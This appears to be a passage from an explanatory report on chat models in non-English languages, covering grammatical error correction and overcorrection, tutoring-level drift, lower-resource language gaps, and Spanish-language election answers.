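Two linguists labelled a sample of inputs by what made them hard, and a model labelled the rest. The most common labels were metaphors (1,086 inputs), cultural references (986) and words with several meanings (948), and others included slang and regional varieties. Some difficulties call for reasoning more than vocabulary. Most systems translated the Italian *Come si dice formaggio in inglese?* as "How do you say cheese in English?", but the translation should keep the word *formaggio* because the question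 otherwise contains its own answer. Other difficulties come from differences between languages. The Turkish suffix *-muş* can mark something the speaker didn't witness, and English has no such suffix, so the translator has to add a word like "apparently". A few inputs are closer to puzzles, such as an English sentence without vowels that has to become a German one without vowels.

According to Zouhar and colleagues, 73% of the benchmark's inputs are translations into English and 14% are translations from English. The benchmark therefore mostly tests whether a model understands another language, including its idioms and jokes, and a model could score much higher without getting better at writing in, for example, Turkish.

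## Correcting a learner's mistakes

Someone correcting a learner has to work out what the learner meant from a faulty sentence, whereas a translator usually starts from a correct one. Suppose the student in İzmir again mistakenly uses the direct-object form of "my landlord" and writes *Dün ev sahibimi yazdım* for "I wrote to my landlord yesterday".

Grammatical error correction means fixing the language errors in a text without changing its meaning. A **minimal edit** changes only what is wrong, which here gives *Dün ev sahibime yazdım*. A **fluency edit** may also rephrase correct but awkward text, as in *Dün ev sahibime mesaj attım* ("I sent my landlord a message yesterday"). The fluency edit may be better if she is about to send the text to someone, but it is misleading as feedback because it suggests that *yazdım* was also a mistake.

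Errors are hard even to define, according to the survey *Grammatical Error Correction* (2022), because what counts as one depends on what the writer seems to have intended. *Ev sahibimi* is correct in *Dün ev sahibimi aradım* ("I called my landlord yesterday"), so if the student meant that she had phoned him, her mistake was the verb.

Correcting her in a conversation takes four abilities:

- **Finding the error.** The model notices that the ending doesn't fit the verb.
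- **Fixing it.** The model supplies *ev sahibime*.
- **Explaining it.** A model could make the right fix and then claim that *yazmak* ("to write") never takes a direct object. That is false, since *mektubu yazdım* ("I wrote the letter") is ordinary Turkish.
- **Choosing when to mention it.** Stopping to correct every slip can kill a conversation. The model could instead ask *Ev sahibine ne zaman yazdın?* ("When did you write to your landlord?"), which shows her the right form without comment.

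Nearly all the evidence concerns finding and fixing.

### Why F0.5 rewards caution

The usual score for minimal edits compares a model's edits with those of a human annotator. Precision (P) is the share of the model's edits that match the annotator's, and recall (R) is the share of the annotator's edits that the model made. F0.5 combines them, with more weight on precision:

F0.5 = 1.25 × P × R ÷ (0.25 × P + R)

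This example compares two models correcting a text with 10 errors, one that edits freely and one that edits sparingly. It also includes the more familiar F1 score, which weights precision and recall equally, for comparison.

| Model | Edits | Right | P | R | F0.5 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eager | 14 | 8 | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Cautious | 6 | 5 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.63 |

The eager model fixes three more errors and wins on F1, but it also makes six bad edits, and F0.5 puts it well behind. The reason is easier to see if we write the same formula in terms of counts:

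F0.5 = 1.25 × right edits ÷ (all edits + 0.25 × errors in the text)

Each extra edit adds 1 to the denominator of F0.5 and, if it is right, 1.25 to the numerator, so an uncertain edit raises the expected score only if its chance of being right is more than 0.8 times the current score. A model with an F0.5 of 0.70 should make an edit only when the edit has at least a 56% chance of being right. Under F1, a model with the same score would need only a 35% chance. A model can still be too cautious, because one that makes no edits scores zero.

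*The MultiGEC-2025 Shared Task on Multilingual Grammatical Error Correction at NLP4CALL* (Masciolini, Caines and colleagues, 2025) justifies the weighting by arguing that a wrong correction harms a learner more than a missed error does. That seems right for most learners, who can't easily tell which corrections to ignore.

### MultiGEC-2025

MultiGEC-2025 was a competition to correct whole texts in 12 European languages: Czech, English, Estonian, German, Greek, Icelandic, Italian, Latvian, Russian, Slovene, Swedish and Ukrainian. It had one track for minimal edits and one for fluency edits. Four teams entered, and three of them covered all 12 languages. The organisers' baseline was the chat model Llama 3.1 8B, prompted with an instruction and one worked example in English.

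The team that won both tracks used Google's Gemma 2, which it had fine-tuned on the competition's training texts. The table gives results, in percent, for seven of the languages in the minimal track.

| Language | Llama, F0.5 | Tuned Gemma, F0.5 | Tuned Gemma, P | Tuned Gemma, R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latvian | 44.7 | 80.3 | 80.8 | 78.3 |
| Ukrainian | 22.7 | 69.2 | 74.3 | 54.1 |
| German | 52.7 | 67.8 | 68.2 | 66.4 |
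| English | 41.6 | 59.6 | 62.2 | 50.8 |
| Russian | 34.7 | 52.2 | 61.1 | 33.0 |
| Slovene | 29.5 | 46.7 | 53.9 | 30.4 |
| Icelandic | 8.2 | 21.1 | 48.0 | 6.5 |

The tuned model beat Llama in all 12 languages, by an average of about 21 points. But the scores don't show which languages models correct best. Gemma scored much higher in Latvian than in English, which has far more training text, so the difference must come largely from the texts and how people annotated them. Learners wrote the Latvian essays, while native speakers wrote the Slovene ones. The Icelandic texts are by native speakers and by second-language speakers writing Master's theses, and may have contained few clear errors.

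The competition is also a weak test of chat models against specialised ones. Llama 3.1 8B is small, and its developer officially supports only three of the 12 languages. The rules forbade entering the texts into commercial models, so the competition didn't include the strongest chat models of the time. Fine-tuning also teaches a model the annotators' habits, such as which commas they fix, and an untuned model has no way to learn these. Still, fine-tuning didn't guarantee a good result. The second-placed team, which mostly used a tuned Llama 3, beat the baseline's F0.5 in only seven languages.

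For the fluency track, the organisers used the Scribendi score, which needs no reference correction. It uses a language model to compare how predictable a text is before and after correction. A system gets 1 point if the text becomes more predictable, 0 if it is unchanged and −1 if it becomes less predictable or differs too much from the original, and these points are averaged over all texts. The score allows for rephrasing, but it barely separates good systems from mediocre ones, because a system can earn full marks by making each text slightly more predictable while leaving most of its errors in place. In the minimal track, which was also scored this way, three systems got a perfect 1.0 in Swedish although their F0.5 scores ranged from 40 to 53.

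In the baseline, when Llama had permission to rephrase English essays, its precision fell from 41.6% to 24.6%, while its recall stayed at about 41%. It made many more changes to the same essays without fixing more of the errors the annotators had marked.

### Later multilingual work

Masciolini and colleagues assembled 17 collections of texts for the competition, but several have only one or two hundred training essays. *Introducing OmniGEC* (2025) describes this as too little for thorough fine-tuning and adds "silver" data, which is corrected automatically instead of by annotators. Its fine-tuned versions of Aya Expanse 8B and Gemma 3 12B had the best multilingual results on paragraphs at the time.

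Tests for smaller languages are only now appearing. WMT26 (2026) added spelling and grammar tasks in Ukrainian, Upper Sorbian and Lower Sorbian. Upper and Lower Sorbian are Slavic minority languages of eastern Germany, with about 30,000 and 7,000 native speakers respectively. In the grammar task, each sentence contains at most one wrong word. The model has to identify any wrong word and give the correct form, for instance *kruwa* ("cow") in place of *kruwje*. The organisers score the two steps separately, so the results should show whether a model that can spot a Sorbian error can also fix it. They have published the task design, but no findings seem to be out yet.

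Including correct sentences is a good choice, since a model that always changes something will lose points on them. Two other choices limit what the results can show about tutoring. The sentences come from translation data, so the errors are probably artificial and may not resemble learners' mistakes. Every team also had to use the same small model, Qwen 3.5 with 2 billion parameters.

### Overcorrection

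Overcorrection means changing text that was already acceptable. The best evidence on overcorrection by recent commercial models comes from Karpo and Chernodub (2026), in *How Far Can Prompting Go for Minimal-Edit Ukrainian Grammatical Error Correction?* They tested 11 commercial models on 1,274 Ukrainian sentences, using a plain prompt and a detailed one. The plain prompt was a one-line request for a corrected sentence. The detailed prompt, in Ukrainian, listed 16 types of error to fix, explained some Ukrainian conventions, gave examples and forbade changes such as swapping in synonyms. The benchmark is mT5, a specialised model that another team fine-tuned in 2023.

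| Model | Prompt | P | R | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mT5, fine-tuned | none | 76.8 | 61.4 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | Plain | 36.9 | 63.0 | 40.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | Detailed | 60.0 | 58.4 | 59.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Plain | 47.6 | 46.2 | 47.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Detailed | 68.5 | 49.8 | 63.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Plain | 41.5 | 58.0 | 44.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Detailed | 63.8 | 63.4 | 63.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Detailed, then optimised | 70.8 | 63.6 | 69.2 |

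With the plain prompt, GPT-5.4 made slightly more of the annotators' corrections than the specialised model did, but it scored low because almost two thirds of its edits matched nothing the annotators had marked. Greater general ability doesn't prevent this. GPT-4.1 mini, an older and much smaller model, scored 41.1 with the same prompt. Karpo and Chernodub suspect that models trained to reason read too much into the task and rewrite more.

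When asked in Ukrainian, every commercial model except the two Claude models scored one to six points lower, because it made even more unnecessary edits. A learner of Ukrainian who writes the request in Ukrainian may therefore get a more heavily rewritten text.

Some of the unnecessary edits fell into patterns:

- **Punctuation.** Models replaced dashes that were fine, and reformatted dialogue in quotation marks into the style that uses dashes. Both styles are acceptable.
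- **Word choice.** They replaced ordinary words with more literary ones, such as *znakhodytsia* ("is located") with *perebuvaie* ("is situated").
- **Variant forms.** Ukrainian has two correct forms of "studied", *navchalys* and *navchalysia*, and models changed whichever one they didn't favour.

In the last two, a text full of slightly literary substitutes no longer sounds like the learner, who may stop using words that were fine.

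Karpo and Chernodub blame correction habits that models learned from English, where most of these alternations don't exist. This is plausible for the variant forms, but it explains the dialogue edits less well, because there the models applied a real Ukrainian convention to sentences that didn't need it.

### What a better prompt costs

Telling a model exactly what to leave alone clearly helps. To get the best result, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 study the remaining mistakes and propose changes to the prompt. They kept only the changes that raised the score on a separate set of sentences. The final prompt is 3,474 tokens long, about 32 times the length of the plain Ukrainian prompt. The developer of a tutoring app could write a prompt like this, but no ordinary learner would.

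That prompt was tuned on a Gemini model. A version tuned on GPT-4.1 mini lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score from 63.7 to 58.0, because Claude became too cautious and its recall dropped by 11 points. The best combination, Gemini 3.1 Pro with the optimised prompt, scored zero on errors in prepositions, conjunctions and verb voice, all of which GPT-4.1 mini had often corrected with the plain prompt. These errors are rare in the test, so missing them barely lowers the overall score. A learner who keeps choosing the wrong preposition would get no help with it from this tutor, despite its high F0.5 score.

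Researchers have also tried to reduce overcorrection without rewriting the rules. *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (2026) uses a majority vote to decide on each edit, and *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026) changes how much text the model gets at once.

### Are the reference answers too narrow?

Some of these "overcorrections" may be good edits that the annotator didn't make. If the reference for the student's sentence is *ev sahibime yazdım* and the model writes *ev sahibimi aradım*, the model has produced correct Turkish and possibly what she meant, but F0.5 still counts a wrong edit and a missed error. Masciolini and colleagues acknowledge the general problem and cite earlier work showing that language models produce more varied corrections, which can be valid without matching a reference. Using several references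 per text makes the score fairer, but only four of their 12 languages have more than one. *A Formal Framework for Fluency-based Multi-Reference Evaluation in Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) extends evaluation with several references to fluency edits.

The reply works for real errors that have more than one solution, but *navchalys* was already correct. Replacing one correct form with another is bad feedback, even if the new sentence is fine, because the learner will think the original was wrong.

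The Ukrainian results give some evidence of how much each kind of edit lowers precision. When GPT-5.4 got the list of rules without any examples, its precision rose from 36.9% to 57.1% and its recall stayed at 63%. If most of its unmatched edits had been attempts to fix real errors, a rule against unnecessary changes should have turned some of them into the annotators' fixes or made the model miss more errors. Neither happened to any large extent, so most of the edits it dropped were probably optional. The switch to a Ukrainian prompt can't explain the improvement, since by itself it lowered GPT-5.4's precision.

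This evidence is indirect, and human ratings would be better. Karpo and Chernodub have no human ratings, ran each set-up only once on one benchmark, and warn that the models may have seen related sentences in training. Masciolini and colleagues read some corrections themselves, but only for six difficult texts in five languages. They found that the winning minimal system corrected slightly too little and that its fluency version sometimes corrected too much, for example in Italian, but they thought the ranking was fair. No larger study has asked teachers to go through these models' unmatched edits and say which were necessary, harmless or wrong.

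### Keeping to the learner's level

A conversation partner also has to speak at a level the learner can follow. Language teachers commonly describe levels with the Common European Framework of Reference (CEFR), which runs from A1 for beginners through A2, B1, B2 and C1 to C2. In *Alignment Drift in CEFR-prompted LLMs for Interactive Spanish Tutoring*, Almasi and Kristensen-McLachlan (2025) tested whether a model stays at one of these levels when told to.

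The study used four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Gemma 3, Mistral and Qwen 2.5. Each model played both tutor and student, with a separate chat history for each role. The tutor's instructions set the level at A1, B1 or C1 and described what a learner at that level can do. Every conversation began with the student writing *Hola* and lasted nine turns. There were 30 conversations for each model at each level, 360 in all.

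The researchers measured difficulty with readability formulas based on word and sentence length, and also looked at message length and grammatical complexity. The instructions worked at first. On one readability scale, where higher means easier, B1 messages averaged 4 to 9 points lower than A1 messages over the whole conversation, and C1 messages averaged 12 to 17 points lower than A1. But the tutors' messages generally became longer and harder as the conversation went on, and the differences between levels shrank. The researchers call this **alignment drift**, and it is one example of how instructions lose their effect over many turns.

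Some of the rise in difficulty is natural, because a first message is usually little more than a greeting. The narrowing gap between levels is more worrying, but the simulated student may have caused it. The student's instructions said only that it was learning Spanish, without giving a level, so a "beginner" could write fluent, complicated Spanish and the tutor could simply be matching it. Real beginners might lead the tutor to return to simpler Spanish. The researchers doubt that human students would make a substantial difference, but they didn't test any.

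The levels may also have been wrong from the start. Even the hardest messages were, on average, about as readable as text for Spanish schoolchildren, which is probably too easy for someone at C1. This comparison is rough because the readability formulas were made for longer texts. At A1, Llama and Gemma also tended to add English translations in brackets, despite being told to write only in Spanish. The researchers discarded those replies and generated new ones, though the translations might have helped a real beginner.

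These are small models from 2024 and early 2025, and current commercial ones may drift less. Developers don't have to rely on an instruction at the start in any case. *Retcon* (2026), a method for English conversations, specifies the level for each turn. *Towards Reducing Foreign Language Anxiety Using Level-Appropriate Embodied Conversational Agents* (2026) describes a conversation partner that checks each reply before the learner gets it:

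1. A program splits the reply into sentences, and a classifier assigns each sentence a CEFR level.
2. Sentences at or below the learner's level count as 1, sentences one level above count as 0.5, and harder ones count as 0. The score is the average.
3. If the score is below a threshold, a second model explains what is too difficult and suggests how to simplify it.

For a learner at A2, a reply with two A2 sentences, one B1 sentence and one B2 sentence scores (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0) ÷ 4 = 0.625. Only sentences above the learner's level lower the score, so a tutor that gave a C1 learner nothing but beginners' sentences would get a perfect score.

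### Whether tutors keep correcting, and whether anyone learns

Almasi and Kristensen-McLachlan also told their tutors to correct the student's mistakes and explain them in detail. They measured only the difficulty of the tutors' messages, so the study doesn't show whether the tutors corrected any mistakes, or whether they were still doing so by the ninth turn. If tutors follow instructions about level less closely as a conversation goes on, the same might happen with instructions about correction, but this is a guess. Testing it would take a simulated student who makes known mistakes at known points, or recordings of real learners.

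There is even less evidence on whether models explain mistakes correctly. The MultiGEC prompt instructed Llama to return only the corrected text, partly to prevent explanations, and the Ukrainian prompts also requested only the corrected sentence. A high F0.5 therefore doesn't show whether a model can explain the Turkish direct-object ending. False explanations could do more harm than false corrections, because a learner may apply an invented rule to new sentences.

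Almasi and Kristensen-McLachlan describe the research on chat models as language tutors as promising but limited, with most of the encouraging results coming from learners of English. In one 2024 study they cite, people enjoyed chatting with a model more than plain reading and responded well when it adapted its difficulty. Enjoyment matters because bored learners give up, but it doesn't measure what they learned. Researchers would have to assign learners at random to practise with or without a chat model, then test them all without it, to know whether the practice improves someone's Turkish or Ukrainian. Results for English can't replace such a trial, because a tutor that makes more mistakes in a language may also teach more of them.

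## Why results fall in lower-resource languages

Chat models mostly do worse in languages with little digital text, though the drop is much smaller for the strongest commercial models than for open ones. The four main explanations are too little training text, tokenisers that split words into many pieces, too little instruction data, and internal processing that relies on English. Their effects are hard to separate because a language with little text usually has the other three problems too.

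### How large the gap is now

*DeepSEA* (Han, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models in 12 Southeast Asian languages. It classes Thai, Vietnamese, Indonesian and Filipino as high-resource and the other eight, including Malay, Javanese, Burmese, Khmer and Lao, as low-resource. The table gives the percentage of school maths problems solved and a reading score from 0 to 100 for how closely an answer matches the expected words.

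| Model | Maths, English | Maths, high | Maths, low | Reading, English | Reading, high | Reading, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.2 | 96.5 | 96.4 | 87.9 | 85.2 | 81.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.8 | 96.4 | 95.4 | 87.1 | 84.3 | 80.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 96.0 | 91.7 | 83.6 | 85.5 | 79.9 | 73.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 93.2 | 78.3 | 36.2 | 71.9 | 48.5 | 37.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.6 | 67.3 | 38.8 | 71.1 | 62.9 | 37.2 |

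Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 86.5% on science questions in English and 86.1% in the low-resource group. So for the best commercial models, the gap in school knowledge has almost disappeared in these languages, while small open models lose more than half of their maths score. However, the maths problems are translated from an old public test, and a model trained on the English answers would do better in every language.

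The available figures for African languages are older. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) compiles results on seven AfroBench tasks in 14 languages. AfroBench covers 64 languages, according to *AfriqueLLM* (2026). GPT-4.1 averaged 81.0 in English and 67.0 in the African languages, with a gap of 3 points on recognising what a user wants and 22 on maths. Gemma 3 27B fell from 79.5 to 52.6. Some of the English scores look wrong, which makes the size of the gap uncertain. GPT-4.1 scored 73.9 on reading comprehension in English and the much weaker Gemma 2 9B scored 93.7, probably because GPT-4.1 gave some answers in a form that the scoring program didn't accept.

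*IndicParam* (Maheshwari, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) contains 13,207 multiple-choice questions in 11 languages, taken from an Indian national exam for future university teachers. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 58% correctly and GPT-5 45%. These scores show that two commercial models from the same year can differ widely. They don't measure a gap with English, because the exam is hard and the paper includes no English version for comparison.

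### Scarce training text

If a Santali verb appears only a few times in a model's training data, the model has little basis for choosing the right form, and the data may not include facts that people record only in Santali.

Some languages have far more text available than others. The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?*, published in August 2026, reports that English accounts for nearly half of all web addresses. Languages of low- and middle-income countries are under-represented even when they have hundreds of millions of speakers. FineWeb-2, a large public collection of non-English web text, contains over four billion documents. Azime and colleagues count 13.3% of them in Russian and less than 0.5% in all African languages combined. The collection has 1.6 billion words of Nepali, which has 19 million speakers, and slightly fewer of Marathi, which has 99 million. Maheshwari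 and colleagues report 800,000 words for Santali, which has nearly eight million speakers.

The World Bank infers that AI will be less useful in lower-resource languages, but gives no model scores. Hakimov and colleagues ran their dialogue games in 30 languages and compared the models' scores in each language with the amount of text in that language in two public web collections. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the languages rank in the same order by score and by amount of text, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.72 for the open-weight models, but only 0.03 and 0.06 for the two commercial systems, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8.

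The amount of text available may not fully explain the results, even for the open models. Languages with a lot of text also tend to have richer speakers, and developers may put more work into languages with more paying customers. Hakimov and colleagues estimated each language's economic weight by taking the GDP of every country where it is official, multiplying it by the share of the population that speaks it, and adding up the results. The open models' scores also correlated with this estimate, with coefficients between 0.22 and 0.78, while the commercial systems' correlations were again close to zero.

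The near-zero correlations are slightly weaker evidence than they look. GPT-5.4 scores about 90 in most of the languages, and some of its lowest scores, such as the one in Romanian, probably come from faults in particular games. If most of the remaining variation is noise, it won't correlate with anything. Faulty games also affect another of the study's comparisons, in which Serbian scored higher than Spanish (55.8 against 54.5) with a seventieth of the text. The fault in the Spanish Clean Up game is probably enough to explain the difference. But even a tie would be remarkable with so little text, and it suggests models transfer a good deal from related languages.

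GPT-5.4's 92 points in Maltese are better evidence that scarce public text doesn't by itself determine how well a model can do, since the public collections hold very little Maltese. Hakimov and colleagues go further and conclude that equal performance is achievable, but not from public web text alone. The second part of that conclusion is less certain because OpenAI and Anthropic don't disclose their training data. They may have licensed books, paid people to write examples or had models generate text in Maltese. Or they may have used much the same web pages as everyone else and trained models that transfer better from English. The scores are consistent with all of these possibilities.

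Maltese may also be better off than most lower-resource languages. The EU publishes its laws in Maltese, which gives developers a large body of translated text, and Bodo and Santali have nothing on that scale. The study covers no language of sub-Saharan Africa or South Asia. In *IndicParam*, Gemini averaged 59.2% on the languages with the least text, slightly above its overall score, but this is mostly because of Sanskrit. Without the two Sanskrit sets, its average falls to about 53.5%. Sanskrit has only slightly more web text than Maithili (16.9 million words against 14.0 million), yet Gemini scored 72.4% in Sanskrit and below 54% in Maithili. The questions differ between the two languages, and scholars have written about Sanskrit in English for over two centuries, so a model can learn much of the exam material from English text.

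According to the Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, 3.4 billion people speak under-represented languages. This joint commitment by AI developers, funders and community organisations aims to make AI tools usable in those languages within five years, partly by creating open datasets.

### Tokenisers that split words into more pieces

Splitting a language into more tokens certainly raises the price, but its effect on quality is less clear.

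GPT-5.4 is priced by the token, so it costs more to use in a language that needs more tokens per word. Token fertility is 3.0 in Maltese and 1.4 in English, so a Maltese text takes 2.14 times as many tokens as an English text with the same number of words. In July 2026, the model's list price was $2.50 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. The table shows the price for a user who gives the model 10,000 words and gets 2,000 back.

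| | English | Maltese |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens read | 14,000 | 30,000 |
| Tokens written | 2,800 | 6,000 |
| Price | 7.7 cents | 16.5 cents |
| Words that fit into 100,000 tokens | about 71,000 | about 33,000 |
| Longest reply under a 500-token limit | about 357 words | about 167 words |

A fixed token limit, such as the 500 tokens that Hakimov and colleagues set for most of their games, can be much tighter in one language than in another, because languages need different numbers of tokens for the same text. Han and colleagues found that Lao takes almost seven times as many tokens as English with GPT-5's tokeniser, and 2.3 times as many with Gemini 3 Pro's.

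Actual bills rose less than this arithmetic suggests. Running all the games with GPT-5.4 cost $24.70 in English and $33.10 in Maltese, an increase of 34% rather than 114%. This may be partly because maps, grids and formatting codes take up the same number of tokens in any language. The length of the games also matters. Latvian and Lithuanian have similar fertility, but the Latvian run cost $32.10 and the Lithuanian one $53.60. Over all nine models, the median non-English language cost 31% more to run than English and scored 10% lower. Irish was the worst case, with the median model costing 2.2 times as much as in English and reaching only 58% of its English score. Similarly, BabelArena's agents used up to about twice as many input tokens in lower-resource languages.

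Fragments might also lower quality, since a model has to assemble a word's meaning from pieces that mean little on their own. But there is good evidence that this isn't the main cause:

- Mistral Large 3, Nemotron 3 Ultra and Apertus share one tokeniser, so they split Maltese identically. Nemotron kept 48% of its English score in Maltese, Mistral 23% and Apertus 11%.
- Claude Opus 4.8 uses 92% more tokens per German word than the median model, and German was still its best language.

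Hakimov and colleagues call fertility a symptom, because a tokeniser splits words into more pieces when there was little text in that language. That seems right for scores, but higher fertility directly raises the user's bill.

### Little instruction data

Marchisio and colleagues' tuning experiments showed that a shortage of instruction data affects which language a model replies in. It is less clear whether the shortage also limits what the model can do in that language.

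In *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis*, Bafna, Li and colleagues (2025) had two eight-billion-parameter models translate single words into 36 languages. Cohere tuned Aya 23 to follow instructions in 23 languages and Meta tuned Llama 3.1 in only eight, but the models had similar average accuracy, except that Aya did much worse when the original word was in Telugu. Llama did well in Indonesian, which Meta doesn't officially support, presumably because its pretraining text contained plenty of Indonesian. Aya did badly in Greek, which Cohere does support. This suggests that, at least for vocabulary, pretraining matters more than which languages a model was tuned in. Translating one word hardly tests a model's ability to follow instructions, though, so the result might not hold for tasks such as writing a formal complaint.

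Studies of models adapted to a region give mixed results. *BURMESE-SAN* (2026), a Burmese benchmark, reports that tuning on Southeast Asian languages can substantially improve a model's Burmese. In *DeepSEA*, the regional model SEA-LION v4 solved 83.8% of the maths problems in low-resource languages, compared with 83.6% for Gemma 3, a general model of the same size. *Sunflower* (2025), an open model for Ugandan languages, scored 37.0% in Luganda and 38.6% in Kinyarwanda on a knowledge test, ahead of open models of similar size but far behind GPT-4o. Regional adaptation can also include extra pretraining, so an improvement would not show that the original model had specifically lacked instruction data.

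### Internal processing that leans on English

Nie and colleagues found that when Llama 3 8B writes in Turkish, English tokens dominate its early and middle layers. *LinguaMap* (2026) cites several such studies as evidence that models often process other languages through internal English representations. If so, a model could arrive at the right answer but then fail to express it in Swahili.

Bafna and colleagues measured how often this happens. They used the logit lens, which takes the model's last step, where it turns its internal state into token probabilities, and applies it to an earlier layer. If the task is to translate the Spanish word for "cat" into Marathi, a middle layer may already give "cat" in English even though the final answer is wrong. The researchers calculated the share of errors that come from this kind of failure:

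translation share = (words right at an inner layer − words right at the end) ÷ words wrong at the end

If a model gets 80 of 100 words right at some inner layer but only 30 at the end, then 50 of its 70 wrong final answers, or 71%, were right at an inner layer. This share was above 50% for 78% of Llama's language pairs and 65% of Aya's. It reached 91% for Llama when translating from Spanish into Marathi. A 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, tested on four pairs, was right at an inner layer about as often as the smaller one but gave the right final answer more often.

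The method applies a looser standard to the inner layers than to the final answer. An inner answer counts if it is right at any layer and in any language except the original word's, while the final answer has to match a list from Google Translate in one particular language. If the list lacks a Marathi synonym, a good answer that uses it is counted as a failed translation. English also made up only 48.5% of the correct inner answers in Llama and 30.7% in Aya, and most of the others were in other large languages.

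More recent work casts doubt on the logit lens. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, used three methods to examine the same internal states in models of seven to nine billion parameters. The plain logit lens found a lot of English. A "tuned" lens, which first adjusts for the differences between early and late layers, mostly found the language of the task, as did a method that compares each state with typical states for each language. How much a model seems to rely on English therefore depends partly on the method used. Bayazit and colleagues had also expected instruction tuning, with its mostly English data, to push models further towards English internally, but it made little difference.

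Sharing internal representations between languages may even help models apply what they learn in English to other languages. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, compared four measures of such sharing in 21 models. They also tuned each model on English tasks and tested it in other languages. The only measure that reliably tracked the results is based on whether the five nearest neighbours of a token's internal state come from other languages. Its rank correlation with cross-lingual transfer was 0.90. The other measures are less reliable because a model's internal states tend to point in similar directions, which makes any two states look alike.

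*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) found that a reasoning model's internal states are closer to English for high-resource languages than for low-resource ones. It measured closeness with cosine similarity, which is vulnerable to the same distortion, though the distortion alone wouldn't obviously produce a difference between languages. Together, these results suggest that models may perform poorly in smaller languages more because they connect them too weakly to what they have learned in larger ones than because they rely on English. This is still tentative, because all ten languages that Holmström and colleagues used to measure sharing are large, and a correlation doesn't show that sharing causes transfer.

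Working in English first can improve a model's results, especially in low-resource languages. Han and colleagues found that models solved maths and science problems at least as well when they reasoned in English as in the language of the question. The benefit was largest in low-resource languages and very small for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They also had models summarise English articles in other languages, either directly or by writing an English summary and then translating it. For SEA-LION, writing the English summary first raised the score for overlap with a reference summary by 4.4 points in low-resource languages and 1.0 in high-resource ones. A weaker model can evidently translate a finished text better than it can condense and translate at the same time.

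### How answers break down

Models sometimes make mistakes in a lower-resource language because they confuse it with a related one. In Ilocano, a language of the Philippines, *lawas* means "week", but in Cebuano, which has many more speakers, it means "body". Han and colleagues found models that misread Ilocano maths problems about weeks as problems about health. The rest of the reasoning may look sensible, so a reader who checks only the arithmetic could miss the error. This was not the most common kind of mistake, but it shows that transfer from a related language can also do harm.

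Models also give answers that aren't in the text they are reading. *DeepSEA* asked them to copy the answer word for word from a passage, and in Burmese and Khmer, four of the five models compared often failed to do this and gave an answer that wasn't in the passage. Han and colleagues call this hallucination, but some of these cases are harmless. Burmese and Khmer have their own numerals, and models often wrote "25" in Western digits when the passage used local ones, which is correct but breaks the instruction to copy.

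Invented words and repetition are harder to measure, and *DeepSEA* doesn't count them separately. But WMT25's Serbian translations contain non-existent words, and BabelArena's agents get stuck in loops. Invented words look odd to native speakers, who have no such clue when a fluent sentence gives the wrong deadline.

### Election answers in Spanish

Spanish is among the languages with the most text online, but chat models still gave worse answers about US elections in Spanish than in English. In June 2026, De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) asked six models that could search the web 15 ordinary voters' questions about each of ten US states for *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, a report from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research nonprofit. Analysts checked the answers against official sources and found 71% of the English answers accurate and complete, compared with 55% of the Spanish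 ones.

All six models did worse in Spanish. GPT-5.5 scored 89% in English and 82% in Spanish, and Meta's Muse Spark scored 61% and 38%. One of the largest gaps was on whether people can vote by mail in a given state, where 77% of English answers were accurate and complete, compared with 42% of Spanish answers.

About 64% of the decline came from answers that were vague or left something out, such as a deadline or an accepted form of identification. Answers that were outdated or plainly wrong rose from 12% to 18%. In both languages, models often stated rules with more certainty than the law supports. For instance, five of the six told Arizona voters that they had five business days after the election to fix a signature problem. The rule for 2026 is five calendar days, so a voter who relied on that answer could miss the deadline.

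The size of the gap is uncertain, because de la Fuente and colleagues asked each question only once and chose states with recently changed or disputed rules. They also tested five of the six models through a developer interface instead of the app that voters use. But the gap is based on 900 answers in each language and appears in every model, so it is probably not due to chance.

A general shortage of Spanish text can't explain it either. Models cited much the same mix of government and other sources in both languages, and the Spanish answers were at least as long. According to ISD, de la Fuente did suggest that fewer sources are available in Spanish, which is plausible for a topic as narrow as Ohio's rules on changing address. Literal translation also lost some details, which blurred the difference between a polling place and a county election office.

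Models may also search less often when the question is in Spanish. In a separate set of questions built on false or misleading claims about elections, one in six Spanish answers had no links, compared with about 3% of English ones. Models still rejected the claims almost equally often, 91% of the time in English and 89% in Spanish. On the ordinary questions, only a third of the answers without sources were complete, and fewer than a tenth of the Spanish answers without sources were. If a failure to search is part of the problem, developers could fix that part without new training text.

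## How far human raters and model judges can be trusted

Analysts can check a chatbot's answer about election rules against the official rules, but they have no such reference for judging whether a student's note to her landlord is polite and sounds like natural Turkish. Researchers instead hire trained native speakers, collect votes from a crowd, or use a model judge, a language model that grades another model's output.

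### Three ways to grade a reply

Trained raters use a rubric that describes what each score means. In the WMT25 rubric for instruction following, for example, a 5 out of 7 means the reply covers the main points of the request but misses some details. Human rating is slow and expensive. If a rater needs five minutes per reply and earns $20 an hour, rating 1,000 replies costs about $1,700, or $5,000 with three raters per reply. Raters also have their own ideas of correct language. Some Serbian annotators, for example, marked down whole texts for using the Latin alphabet.

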